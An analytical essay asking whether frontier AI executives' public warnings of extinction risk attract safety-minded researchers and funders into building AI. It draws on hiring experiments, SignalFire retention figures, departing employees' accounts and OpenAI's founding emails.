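# Do AI executives' warnings of catastrophe draw safety-minded researchers into building frontier AI?

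## What exactly is the charge, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known of the frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable general AI models. Their chief executives have all publicly endorsed the view that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and all three companies employ researchers who share that fear. Critics argue that the warnings draw worried researchers and donors into the industry the warnings are about, so that people who might have restrained it end up building it. Defenders answer that somebody will build these systems anyway, and that a company will take more care if it has worried people in it.

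### Two kinds of work

Technical jobs at a frontier AI company fall roughly into two kinds. Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI models able to do more. It includes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Safety work is research, testing and policy that aims to keep models from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to get an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. It also includes running the tests required by the company's safety framework, a published set of rules on which risks to test for and what safeguards each level of risk calls for.

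Some work falls on both sides of the division. For example, a technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions reliably is alignment work, but it also gives the company something to sell. A safety-minded researcher, meaning someone who chooses a job partly out of concern about catastrophic AI risk, may work in either safety or pretraining. The wider safety community includes the researchers, funders, nonprofits and advocates who work to reduce that risk, both inside and outside the companies.

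### What the executives have said

Risk talk, meaning public statements by a company's leaders that AI could cause a catastrophe, is older than OpenAI. In February 2015, nearly a year before the company was founded, its future chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Meta's leaders had not signed, according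 to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This difference is useful because studying how risk talk affects recruitment requires companies without it for comparison.

The warnings have continued as the companies have grown. Within about a week in September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceX all urged a slowdown in AI development, as Natasha Lennard reported in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). They said they feared the tools would become too powerful too soon.

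### Ellen's post and the replies to it

Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* is a short online post that states the charge, backed by a long argument. Ellen argues that a technical safety researcher who takes a job at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm in expectation, which is a stronger claim than saying such researchers achieve little.

Part of the case is technical. Ellen thinks safety researchers cannot catch up, because other engineers are making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world faster than anyone can invent general methods of containing the resulting systems. Ellen also thinks safety work advances capabilities, since methods for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building those abilities. Another part of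 the case concerns commercial pressure. A company can tell its staff to do work they never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues are bad for a person's judgement about safety.

The last reason is safety-washing, which means presenting work or a company as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. Ellen wrote that looking serious about safety "helps labs to recruit idealistic capability researchers", and also helps them lobby politicians and market to consumers. So having a safety team helps a lab recruit, whatever the team's research is worth. The recruits Ellen describes are capabilities researchers, not the safety researchers the post addresses.

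Ellen gives no hiring figures, and the one specific allegation about staff, that Google managers were pushing DeepMind's safety researchers to spend hours on its Gemini models, is second-hand, as Ellen says. More importantly for the question about executives, neither of Ellen's examples of safety-washing is a chief executive's warning of catastrophe. One is a plan to build AI that will align stronger AI, and the other is attractive pictures of what goes on inside a model. Evidence that a good safety team attracts idealists would therefore support Ellen's argument without showing that executives' warnings attract them too.

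Much of the argument under the post concerns 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a job board. Ellen objected that the board listed product engineering and IT support jobs at AI companies while promising that its listings would help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours took down one listing Ellen had flagged, because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. It kept the rest, and replied that working at one of the companies can be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. Ellen also quotes, with some exasperation, a longer article in which the organisation called the line between capabilities and safety research "extremely fuzzy" and suggested that some capabilities work may reduce risk. Another commenter asked whether these recommendations make the companies look more reputable.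 If they do, the safety community itself would be partly responsible for drawing researchers to them.

The most developed defence in the thread rests on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person turned the job down. The commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. The company will then have fewer people saying the technology could kill everyone, which the commenter thought matters because an organisation's beliefs drift towards what its members say persuasively. The commenter recommended capabilities jobs too, partly because colleagues find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a worried safety specialist.

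For capabilities jobs, the commenter assumed that a replacement would do the work about as well. But the same comment supposes that safety-minded applicants are more skilled, and if so, hiring them speeds the company up. Ellen draws that conclusion and would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. Neither side settled the factual questions of how large the skill gap is and whether the extra concern for safety is worth the added speed.

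### Co-optation

Co-optation happens when an organisation absorbs possible opponents in a way that blunts their opposition. The classic account is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity across a poor part of the South, and that promised to work through local institutions. Its leaders headed off threats to the agency by bringing outsiders into its decision-making.

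Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible place in order to look legitimate. The outsiders share the burdens of power and the responsibility for it, but the organisation keeps the power. Informal co-optation happens when outsiders are strong enough to obstruct the organisation, so it has to make real concessions. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, took in farming interests backed by the powerful Farm Bureau, and they turned the agency away from some of its original aims.

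Selznick's distinction makes it harder to use "co-optation" as a plain accusation. If safety-minded staff resemble the outsiders in the formal case, they lend an AI company respectability and change little. If they resemble the farm interests, the company has had to give way to people it cannot do without, which is roughly what defenders of working inside hope for. The sociologist William Gamson later narrowed the term to challengers who gain access without gaining changes in policy, which builds the critics' conclusion into the definition. Selznick's definition is better for testing the charge because it leaves open whether the insiders change policy.

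The comparison is weak in one respect. The farm interests kept an organised base outside the agency, the Farm Bureau, and could use it to threaten the agency. A researcher who joins Anthropic brings scarce skills but has no comparable organisation behind them. Such researchers' influence inside the company may therefore depend on how strong the safety community remains outside it.

### The four claims

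The charge comes apart into four claims:

1. Risk talk makes safety-minded people readier to join the companies or to fund them.
2. Once in, these people add to AI capabilities.
3. The safety community outside loses people, money or critics.
4. Better practice inside the companies does not make up for this.

The full charge needs all of these claims, but a weaker one could hold without claim 2 or claim 3, since a critic could object to safety-minded staff speeding up AI or to the damage to the outside community, even if only one of these were happening. Without claim 1, safety-minded staff might do just as much harm, but the executives' warnings would not be to blame.

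Each claim is about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, statement or decision. Suppose a company has hired 100 safety-minded researchers, and 80 of them would have come anyway for the pay, the colleagues or the computing power (the numbers are invented). Risk talk then accounts for the other 20. Its effect depends on what those 20 did at the company, compared with what they would have done elsewhere and what their replacements would have done at the company.

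None of the four requires bad faith. An executive who sincerely fears extinction and says so in public may draw in more idealists than a cynic would, because the sincere executive is more convincing. Proof that the executives are sincere or cynical would not settle whether the charge is true.

People often confuse this charge with the more familiar complaint that talk of doom is advertising. Michael Serazio, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), argued that companies valued so highly need to be selling something enormously powerful, and that a technology capable of causing extinction qualifies. Richard Seymour made a similar point about investment in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin. In The Intercept, Lennard left open what the executives believe and called their warnings a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms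 AI already causes.

Those complaints concern customers, investors and the public, while the co-optation charge concerns a much smaller group, people who already worry about AI and could help either to build it or to hold it back. The critics also disagree about the danger. Seymour's article presents extinction as a fantasy, whereas Ellen's argument is strongest if the danger is real, because only then are the recruits hastening a catastrophe. The two charges also depend on different evidence. Lennard mentioned that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the September warnings, which counts slightly against the advertising theory but has no bearing on recruitment. Both charges could still be true, just as a warning can be both sincere and good for business. Serazio made that point about warnings in reply to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned that month and denied that the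 fears were a marketing stunt.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the claim about recruitment would be a change in behaviour that follows the warnings, such as more applications from safety-minded people after a public statement, or recruits turning down equal pay at a company whose leaders dismiss the risk. Early investors who named AI risk as their reason for investing would count too. If a larger share of a company's hires were still there two years later, that would fit the claim but could have many other causes. Evidence against the claim would be that companies with dismissive leaders attracted the same people just as easily, or that the warnings put safety-minded people off. The effect of the warnings is hard to isolate because a company whose leaders talk about risk usually differs in other ways. It may have a stronger safety team, better models or faster-growing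 shares, and many recruits will have been worried about AI long before any executive spoke.

Safety-minded staff have added to capabilities only if they made models better, or made them available sooner, than their likely replacements would have. Their presence in pretraining teams isn't enough to show this. Safety research that became a selling point for a product also supports the critics' case, even if nobody intended it to. Evidence that the companies could have filled the same posts with equally able people who had no interest in safety would weaken that case. But if safety-minded staff are easy to replace in safety work too, they deserve little credit for what the safety teams achieve.

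Growth at safety nonprofits would not by itself refute the claim about the outside community, because their headcounts and budgets may grow for years while the companies take most of the best candidates. Not every safety-minded hire is a loss to that community, since some of those people would otherwise have worked in banking. Better evidence for the claim would be research groups that lost senior staff to the companies and could not replace them, donors who put money into a company that they would otherwise have given to a nonprofit, or critics who stopped criticising the companies once they or their friends worked there. Evidence against it would include employees who criticise their employers in public and a steady flow of people and money from the companies back to independent work.

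The hardest question to judge is whether better practice inside the companies makes up for the harm. Defenders need dated cases in which safety-minded staff changed a decision to the company's disadvantage, such as a delayed release, or a safety framework that the company kept to when a competitor pulled ahead. Critics can point to rules that a company loosened under pressure and to safety staff whom managers overruled. Even with a complete record, the benefits and harms would be hard to weigh, because there is no common unit for comparing a month's delay, a better test for dangerous abilities and a rival that sped up in response. The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. If Ellen is right that nobody can invent safety methods fast enough to contain these systems, no amount of safety work inside the companies can make up for even a small acceleration. Someone who thinks alignment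 is difficult but solvable could accept every fact that Ellen cites and still reach the opposite conclusion.

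## Do warnings of catastrophe help AI companies hire?

A warning that AI could kill everyone probably puts some job applicants off. For the charge that such warnings draw safety-minded researchers into AI companies to be true, they must, on balance, attract people who are worried about AI. Field experiments give fairly good evidence that people apply more often, and ask for less pay, when an employer advertises a social purpose. But the messages in those experiments were about charity, and the effect of warnings can't be separated from those of pay, products and growth in AI companies' hiring figures.

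### How a warning could attract someone

Workers who care about an organisation's purpose will often work there for less pay than they would ask elsewhere. In a well-known 2005 model by the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, an employer whose mission matches a worker's values can rely less on financial rewards to get the same effort, so both sides gain when workers choose employers whose mission they share.

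A simplified version fits in one line. Someone choosing between companies A and B picks A if

w_A + m_A > w_B + m_B

where w is the pay on offer and m is how much pay the person would give up to serve that company's mission. Suppose A offers a researcher $1 million a year and B offers $3 million (the figures are invented). The researcher will join A only if its mission is worth over $2 million a year more to them than B's. For someone who thinks a company does harm, m is negative.

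A chief executive's warning could help or hurt hiring. Applicants can't see what a company's leaders think about human extinction, but a public statement gives them a clue. To someone who already fears AI, a warning suggests that managers will listen and colleagues will share the worry.

Warnings of catastrophe are less useful to job applicants when every employer issues them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so their signatures can't help an applicant choose between their companies. An applicant has to look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as the safety research a company publishes or the releases it has delayed. Altman's case shows that a company can have a poor reputation for safety even when its leader warns of catastrophe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman told The New Yorker that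 so many safety researchers had left OpenAI because his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety.

Sharing a company's fear of AI does not by itself give researchers a reason to help build it. They must also believe that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company builds it, that it matters a great deal who gets there first, and that the company would be more careful than its rivals. If they accept all three claims, then the more dangerous they think AI is, the stronger their reason to join and help the company stay ahead. The danger is instead a reason to stay away for anyone who rejects the first claim or doubts that the company is more careful.

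In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, largely because of a belief that the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI deeply understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh then worked on training models to operate computers, which is capabilities work, and later led a research infrastructure team. The safety argument thus helped recruit someone who did not go into safety work. However, Zarkesh attributes the decision to a belief about Anthropic's people and founding premise, and mentions no particular warning by Amodei. An outsider could form such a belief from public warnings, but also from published research or friends at the company.

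### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their own staff

The argument for building powerful AI first depends on rivals being untrustworthy. Jeff Wu is well placed to compare how OpenAI and Anthropic handle this, because he has worked at both. He spent six years at OpenAI, partly on the team that studied how to keep smarter-than-human AI obedient to people, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left.

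New York Magazine interviewed Wu and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an article of 5 October 2026. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarised the interviews. Wu said that OpenAI emphasised the enormous benefits of AI, which meant playing down the most extreme risks to some degree, and that Anthropic emphasised the dangers, which required a story that made its competitors evil. In that story, OpenAI and China were irresponsible, so Anthropic had to push the race forward.

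Other people who have left Anthropic describe something similar. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead (*Scoop*, 2026). Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an incentive to keep a gloomy view of its competitors, because judging them more charitably would make it harder to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds.

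All three had resigned, and people who quit over a company's direction will probably describe its reasoning less kindly than those who stay. Their agreement is still some evidence, since they worked in different jobs and Wu had seen both companies from the inside. If Wu is right, the leaders of both companies warned the public about extinction, but only Anthropic made the danger its main reason for continuing to build AI. Worried researchers might then join mostly because of the argument about rivals, which begins with the public warning.

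Wu's comparison is limited as evidence about hiring because it describes what employees hear, which bears more on why they stay and how hard they work than on why they applied. Coxon's description of life at Anthropic has the same limit. Coxon told New York Magazine that staff called themselves "ants" and would quickly switch to lower-status work that interested them less if the company's mission needed it. This fits Besley and Ghatak's model, except that workers in the model give up pay rather than status.

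### Two experiments on employers that do good

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), the management researcher Vanessa Burbano tested whether people ask for less pay after learning that an employer does good works. For the first experiment, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. She recruited 500 workers in the United States for a short paid survey that could lead to a one-minute job interpreting an image. While the workers waited to hear whether they qualified, a random selection of them read about the company's charitable giving. Burbano discarded duplicate, inconsistent and careless responses, which left 434 workers, 342 of whom had seen one of four versions of the charity message.

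Each worker then marked every payment between nothing and 30 cents that they would accept for the job. The company drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had marked that amount. Nobody gains by exaggerating under this rule, because asking for too much can't raise the payment and may lose a worker a job they would have been glad to do.

Workers who saw no message asked for 15.8 cents on average, while those who saw one asked for 14.0 cents, or 11% less. This average result is weak, since the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The effect was much clearer among the best workers, those with perfect approval ratings for past work. Without a message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and a message cut that gap by about 6 cents.

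The second experiment used Elance, a marketplace where businesses hired freelancers such as programmers and designers for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars. This time the employer was a real start-up, and freelancers who learned about its social responsibility bid 44% less for the same job.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job. The three economists set up a real data-entry firm and posted the same short advertisement on Craigslist, a classified advertising site, in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied, and the firm sent each of them one of four emails at random, offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Two of the emails also included four sentences saying that the firm charged its charitable clients only what the work cost, because it wanted to help them make the world a better place.

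Those four sentences about good works raised applications by about 24%. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour increased them by about 32%.

The message also brought in better workers. The economists estimate that people who applied after reading it worked faster and more accurately than the others, and that their output cost the firm about 25% less per unit. If something similar happens at AI companies, counting safety-minded recruits would understate what the companies gain from them. Such an effect would also support Ellen's side of the dispute about replaceability.

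### How far the experiments carry over to AI researchers

A researcher who can earn millions differs greatly from someone doing data entry for $11 an hour, so the percentages won't transfer, but the direction of the effect might. Both studies found that the message either worked especially well on more capable people or attracted them. Burbano also cites research showing that scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them do and publish science. AI researchers are more like those scientists than like Mechanical Turk workers. But this suggests a rival explanation, that the research itself attracts them, since a frontier AI company can offer fascinating research whatever its leaders say about extinction.

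A bigger problem is that neither employer told applicants that its main product might be catastrophic. Burbano's fictitious company gave money to charity, and Hedblom's firm served charities at cost. The experiments support the idea that a good purpose attracts workers, but they don't show whether applicants would take a warning about AI as a sign of a good purpose or a bad one. An AI company could test this fairly cheaply by sending interested candidates one of two job descriptions at random, identical except that one includes a paragraph on extinction risk. It could then compare the application rates of people who were already worried about AI with those of people who weren't.

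Burbano's follow-up survey suggested that the first result had less to do with altruism than with workers reading the charity message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. Burbano told Columbia Business School that "even purely self-interested individuals prefer socially responsible employers." If warnings about AI work the same way, they make a company look conscientious and attract people who want a decent employer but have no special fear of AI. The company would hire more easily, but few of those recruits would otherwise have worked at a safety nonprofit.

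Each worker in these experiments dealt with a single employer, which either mentioned its good works or said nothing about them, whereas AI companies compete for staff. When three rival companies all warn of extinction, the warnings may do little to move people between them, although they could still bring people in from universities or other industries. After the safety researcher Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Lazzaro (2024) argued in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that a company's commitment to safety might be becoming important in hiring. Lazzaro added that the same wish to do right could help the US government recruit AI experts, since it can't compete on salary. An executive's warning might therefore help a different employer recruit.

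### SignalFire's figures on hiring and retention

Press reports about Anthropic's success in attracting staff rely heavily on one set of figures from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. SignalFire used its database of public LinkedIn profiles to compare companies' two-year retention rates, the share of hires who were still at the company two years later. The last column of the table adds whether each company's chief executive signed the extinction statement of May 2023.

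| Company | Two-year retention rate | Chief executive signed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 67% | Yes |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | No |

SignalFire also reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that moves between DeepMind and Anthropic favoured Anthropic by nearly 11 to 1.

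Anthropic's top retention rate fits the view that worry about AI helps companies hire. PBS describes it as a company that has long pitched itself as more responsible and safety-minded than its rivals. But retention rates don't track the signatures. OpenAI, whose chief executive had been warning about superhuman AI since before the company existed, kept only a slightly larger share of its staff than Meta and a much smaller share than DeepMind. If public warnings alone kept people in their jobs, OpenAI should have done better. It may well be that warnings work only when staff believe them, and that staff believed Anthropic more than OpenAI, but LinkedIn profiles can't show that.

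SignalFire doesn't mention safety in its own explanation. It credits Anthropic's tolerance of unconventional thinkers, the freedom it gives researchers, flexible working and a lack of office politics about job titles. It adds that engineers like to work on products they use themselves, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, was becoming a favourite among developers.

The comparison with Meta matters most here, but it is the weakest. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division as a separate company, so SignalFire used Meta as a whole, including its advertising, hardware and social media staff. A two-year retention rate also doesn't distinguish people who were laid off from people who chose to leave, and Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts in late 2022 and early 2023. Meta's 64% retention rate is therefore not a measure of how AI researchers feel about working for a company whose leaders don't warn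 of extinction.

The 80% figure covers people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*), before the extinction statement came out. The statement and later warnings may have encouraged them to stay, but can't have brought them in. These were also Anthropic's earliest employees, since the company was founded in 2021. Early employees at any start-up are likely to be unusually committed and to hold shares worth waiting for.

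SignalFire doesn't say how many people each percentage covers. If it were 200 hires, for example, chance alone could easily move a rate of 80% by five points in either direction, so Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind means very little. SignalFire also didn't check the profiles against company records, and it warns that they may contain errors or incomplete dates.

DeepMind's figure may also overstate how content its researchers are. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that DeepMind was enforcing agreements that barred some researchers from joining a rival for 6 to 12 months, on full salary. Researchers waiting out that period might still list DeepMind as their employer. The agreements should also have slowed moves to Anthropic, which makes the ratio of nearly 11 to 1 more striking.

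### Why 8 to 1 may mean much less than it seems

Ratios of moves between companies are easy to misread when the companies differ in size. If 40 of a large company's 2,000 engineers leave for a smaller company, and 5 of the smaller company's 500 engineers go the other way, the ratio of moves is 8 to 1. But an engineer at the large company is only twice as likely to switch, because 2% of its engineers left, compared with 1% at the smaller company.

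SignalFire's wording leaves it unclear whether its ratio compares rates or raw counts. "8 times more likely" suggests rates, but SignalFire also says that some of the movement from DeepMind was to be expected from a larger team of long-serving staff, a caution that would matter more for raw counts. Without the headcounts, readers can't tell which it is.

Even a true comparison of rates could mislead about which company engineers prefer, because a growing company has more jobs to fill. For example, two companies might each have 1,000 engineers, none of whom cares which of the two they work for. If one company hires 400 people this year, the other hires 50, and each finds a tenth of its recruits at the other, then 40 people move one way and 5 the other. Because the companies are the same size, the ratio of the rates is also 8 to 1.

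Many of engineers' preferences have nothing to do with extinction. Nolan reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. To stop people leaving for a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI had reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more. OpenAI still trailed Anthropic in retention, so pay alone doesn't explain the gap. But shares in a younger company can grow faster, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's and Google's at important programming tests when Nolan wrote, so an ambitious engineer with no interest in safety could have had good reasons to move.

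All these figures leave out people whom the warnings put off. A researcher who reads that AI may kill everyone and goes into climate modelling doesn't appear in a count of moves between AI companies. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, made the related point that press coverage follows people who move from one AI company to another and tends to miss those who leave the field.

### Companies whose leaders dismiss the danger

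Meta is the best available test of whether a company can hire without risk talk. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research for years, considers discussions of existential risk ridiculous, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported that by late November 2025 he was leaving to found a start-up after clashing with Meta's leadership over the direction of research. LeCun, a prominent sceptic of extinction risk, was therefore still Meta's chief AI scientist during its large recruitment drive in mid-2025.

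Meta's recruitment drive partly succeeded. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions. It hired Daniel Gross, who had co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever. According to Jackson, two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, went to Meta from Anthropic. So a company that dismisses the danger can recruit from companies that take it seriously.

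Amodei took the size of Meta's offers as evidence that a mission attracts employees. Anthropic refused to match Meta's pay, and Amodei said on a podcast that several employees had turned Meta down and some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He thought Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which money can't buy. On this view, Meta had to raise w in the earlier inequality because its m was low.

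That reading is reasonable, but Amodei has an obvious interest in it, and Altman made a very similar claim about OpenAI, whose reputation among safety researchers is very different from Anthropic's. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, though he conceded that a few great ones had left. Meta also had other weaknesses as an employer. Jackson lists disappointing models, sexually explicit chatbots, copyright lawsuits and privacy violations, and notes that only 3 of the 14 people who wrote its 2023 paper on the Llama model still worked there. A researcher might want a great deal of money to join such a company for reasons unrelated to extinction.

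Anthropic has a safety mission, but it also has large amounts of computing power and popular products, so we can't tell from its record alone how many people would come for the mission without them. Safe Superintelligence had a clear safety mission and a famous founder but no product, and Gross, one of its co-founders, left. One departure is very little evidence, but it suggests that a mission is not enough to keep everyone. Thinking Machines, another young AI company, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had also lost several senior people by January 2026. Fortune attributed the difficulties of such companies to lower pay, less secure access to computer chips, and having few or no products on the market.

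Microsoft's recruiting also suggests that money attracts people to AI companies. Jackson wrote that Microsoft reportedly hired about two dozen people from DeepMind and, in competitive cases, offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million in shares.

### What recruiters and recruits say

Anthropic's own recruiters say its mission attracts people. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, who ran recruitment for its sales and marketing teams, said that candidates for every job have an interview about culture, and that Anthropic will turn down excellent people who don't care about its mission. The article describes that mission as ensuring AI transforms the world safely, and calls it the company's main attraction. About 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted.

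This is promotional material from an investor's blog and a recruiter with a company to promote. The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, because an employer that screens for enthusiasm makes its offers to people who are already keen. The rate was even higher for sales and marketing jobs, at 95%. If fear of catastrophe were the main draw, one might expect the highest rate among researchers, who understand the technology and could do something about it. Engineers tend to have more competing offers than salespeople, which may explain the difference. Still, a company with such a high acceptance rate probably attracts people for many reasons.

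Screening for belief in the mission also makes it harder to learn about motives by asking. Candidates soon learn that concern about AI helps them get the job, and after a few years of giving that answer, they may be unsure themselves how much the salary mattered. Zarkesh's letter is more credible on this point than a current employee's statement because its author no longer had a job to protect. 虎嗅网 drew a similar conclusion about the eight people New York Magazine interviewed, writing that they had known AI was risky and had even joined because of it. But these people had left, and most had come to distrust the companies' leaders, so they can't represent the thousands of employees who joined for other reasons and are still there.

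Safety training programmes such as MATS, which places people who want to do safety research with experienced mentors, could provide a better sample. Most MATS participants are worried about AI before they apply, so the jobs they take afterwards would show how worried people choose between AI companies, nonprofits and universities. To test the effect of executives' warnings, researchers would also need to ask participants what else had attracted them, because a graduate who picks Anthropic over a nonprofit may have wanted its computers, its mentors or a work visa.

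Joe Carlsmith was worried about AI long before getting a job offer from Anthropic. In early 2019, about two years before Anthropic existed, Carlsmith began working full-time at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Carlsmith joined and later led a team there that studied whether powerful AI would arrive soon and turn out badly. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) announced Carlsmith's move to the company to help design Claude's character. Anthropic's leaders can't have been the original source of Carlsmith's worry, but their warnings may have made the company look like a place where someone with that worry could work.

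## Did worry about AI risk supply the companies' founders and early money?

Like Carlsmith, many of the founders and first funders of the frontier AI companies were worried about AI before those companies existed. Worry was a main reason for starting OpenAI and Anthropic, though it probably mattered less to the founding of DeepMind. Worried investors also paid for much of Anthropic's early growth. But several of the most important funders had learned to fear AI from writers outside the industry, so executives' warnings explain only part of their support.

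### DeepMind and its first worried investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In an online interview the next year, Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered disease. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said on the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that Hassabis planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead over everyone else, then at some point stop and use the lead to make AI safer. Tallinn said the plan stopped working once OpenAI and other rivals appeared.

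Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. He learned about AI risk from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the first organisations to study the dangers of superhuman AI. Tallinn was sceptical until they talked for four hours in an airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He later invested in DeepMind and sat on its board.

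Tallinn has written that his fund did not invest in DeepMind's first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with only about 1% of the company. The safety community may have helped DeepMind more by making introductions. Hassabis and Legg got to know Peter Thiel, a richer early investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute organised.

### What Altman and Musk wrote to each other

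OpenAI's founding is much better documented, because many of the founders' emails became public after Musk sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015, three months after his blog post about the threat from superhuman AI, Altman told Musk he doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran.

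In June, Altman sent a fuller plan for a group of 7 to 10 people to try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also wanted Musk's public support to help with recruiting.

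The emails are good evidence that fear of AI was part of the plan from the start, rather than added later for publicity. They are weaker evidence of what Altman believed, because he was asking for help from Musk, who was very rich and had already compared AI to summoning a demon. Altman therefore had a reason to mention safety whether or not he was worried about it.

Musk's fear was partly about who would control AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be terrible because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Someone could share that fear while believing alignment is easy. OpenAI therefore owed its existence to worry about AI in a broad sense, including the worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would control it.

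In the June email, Altman had a letter about regulating AI ready to publish, but he suggested waiting until the new lab was under way. He would then release it with a message saying that, now that they were starting the lab, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was clearly considering how a public statement on safety would fit with the lab's launch, but he gave no reason for the delay and did not suggest that the letter would attract staff.

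### Recruiting with a mission

Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought it most important that the launch announcement appeal to the researchers he and the other founders wanted to hire. Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

In their draft opening paragraphs, Musk and Altman promised AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, from a nonprofit with no need to make money for investors. They admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal would matter more to the best people in the field. Neither draft mentioned extinction or any other catastrophe, although the published announcement later said that human-level AI could do immense damage if people built or used it wrongly. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's founders used a mission to recruit, but only weak evidence that they used warnings, because they described the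 mission mostly by its benefits.

The recruits gave up a lot of money. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, then added $100,000 the day after the launch, after Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing massive counter-offers. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, according to a summary Brockman wrote in February 2016. The team also got shares in Y Combinator, which would be worth about $260,000 at Brockman's conversion rate. Even counting those shares, Zaremba earned about $700,000 a year less than Facebook had offered.

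In the earlier inequality, Zaremba's m for OpenAI had to exceed his m for Facebook by at least that much. But m includes everything about the job apart from pay, such as brilliant colleagues and the freedom to publish, so there is no way to tell how much of the $700,000 reflected concern about safety.

### Sutskever's email about openness

In January 2016 Musk received an email arguing that OpenAI's plan to give away its research would not solve the safety problem and might well make AI more dangerous. The archive hides the sender's name, but a fuller copy published by Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis". Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy", at least in the short term, "for recruitment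 purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

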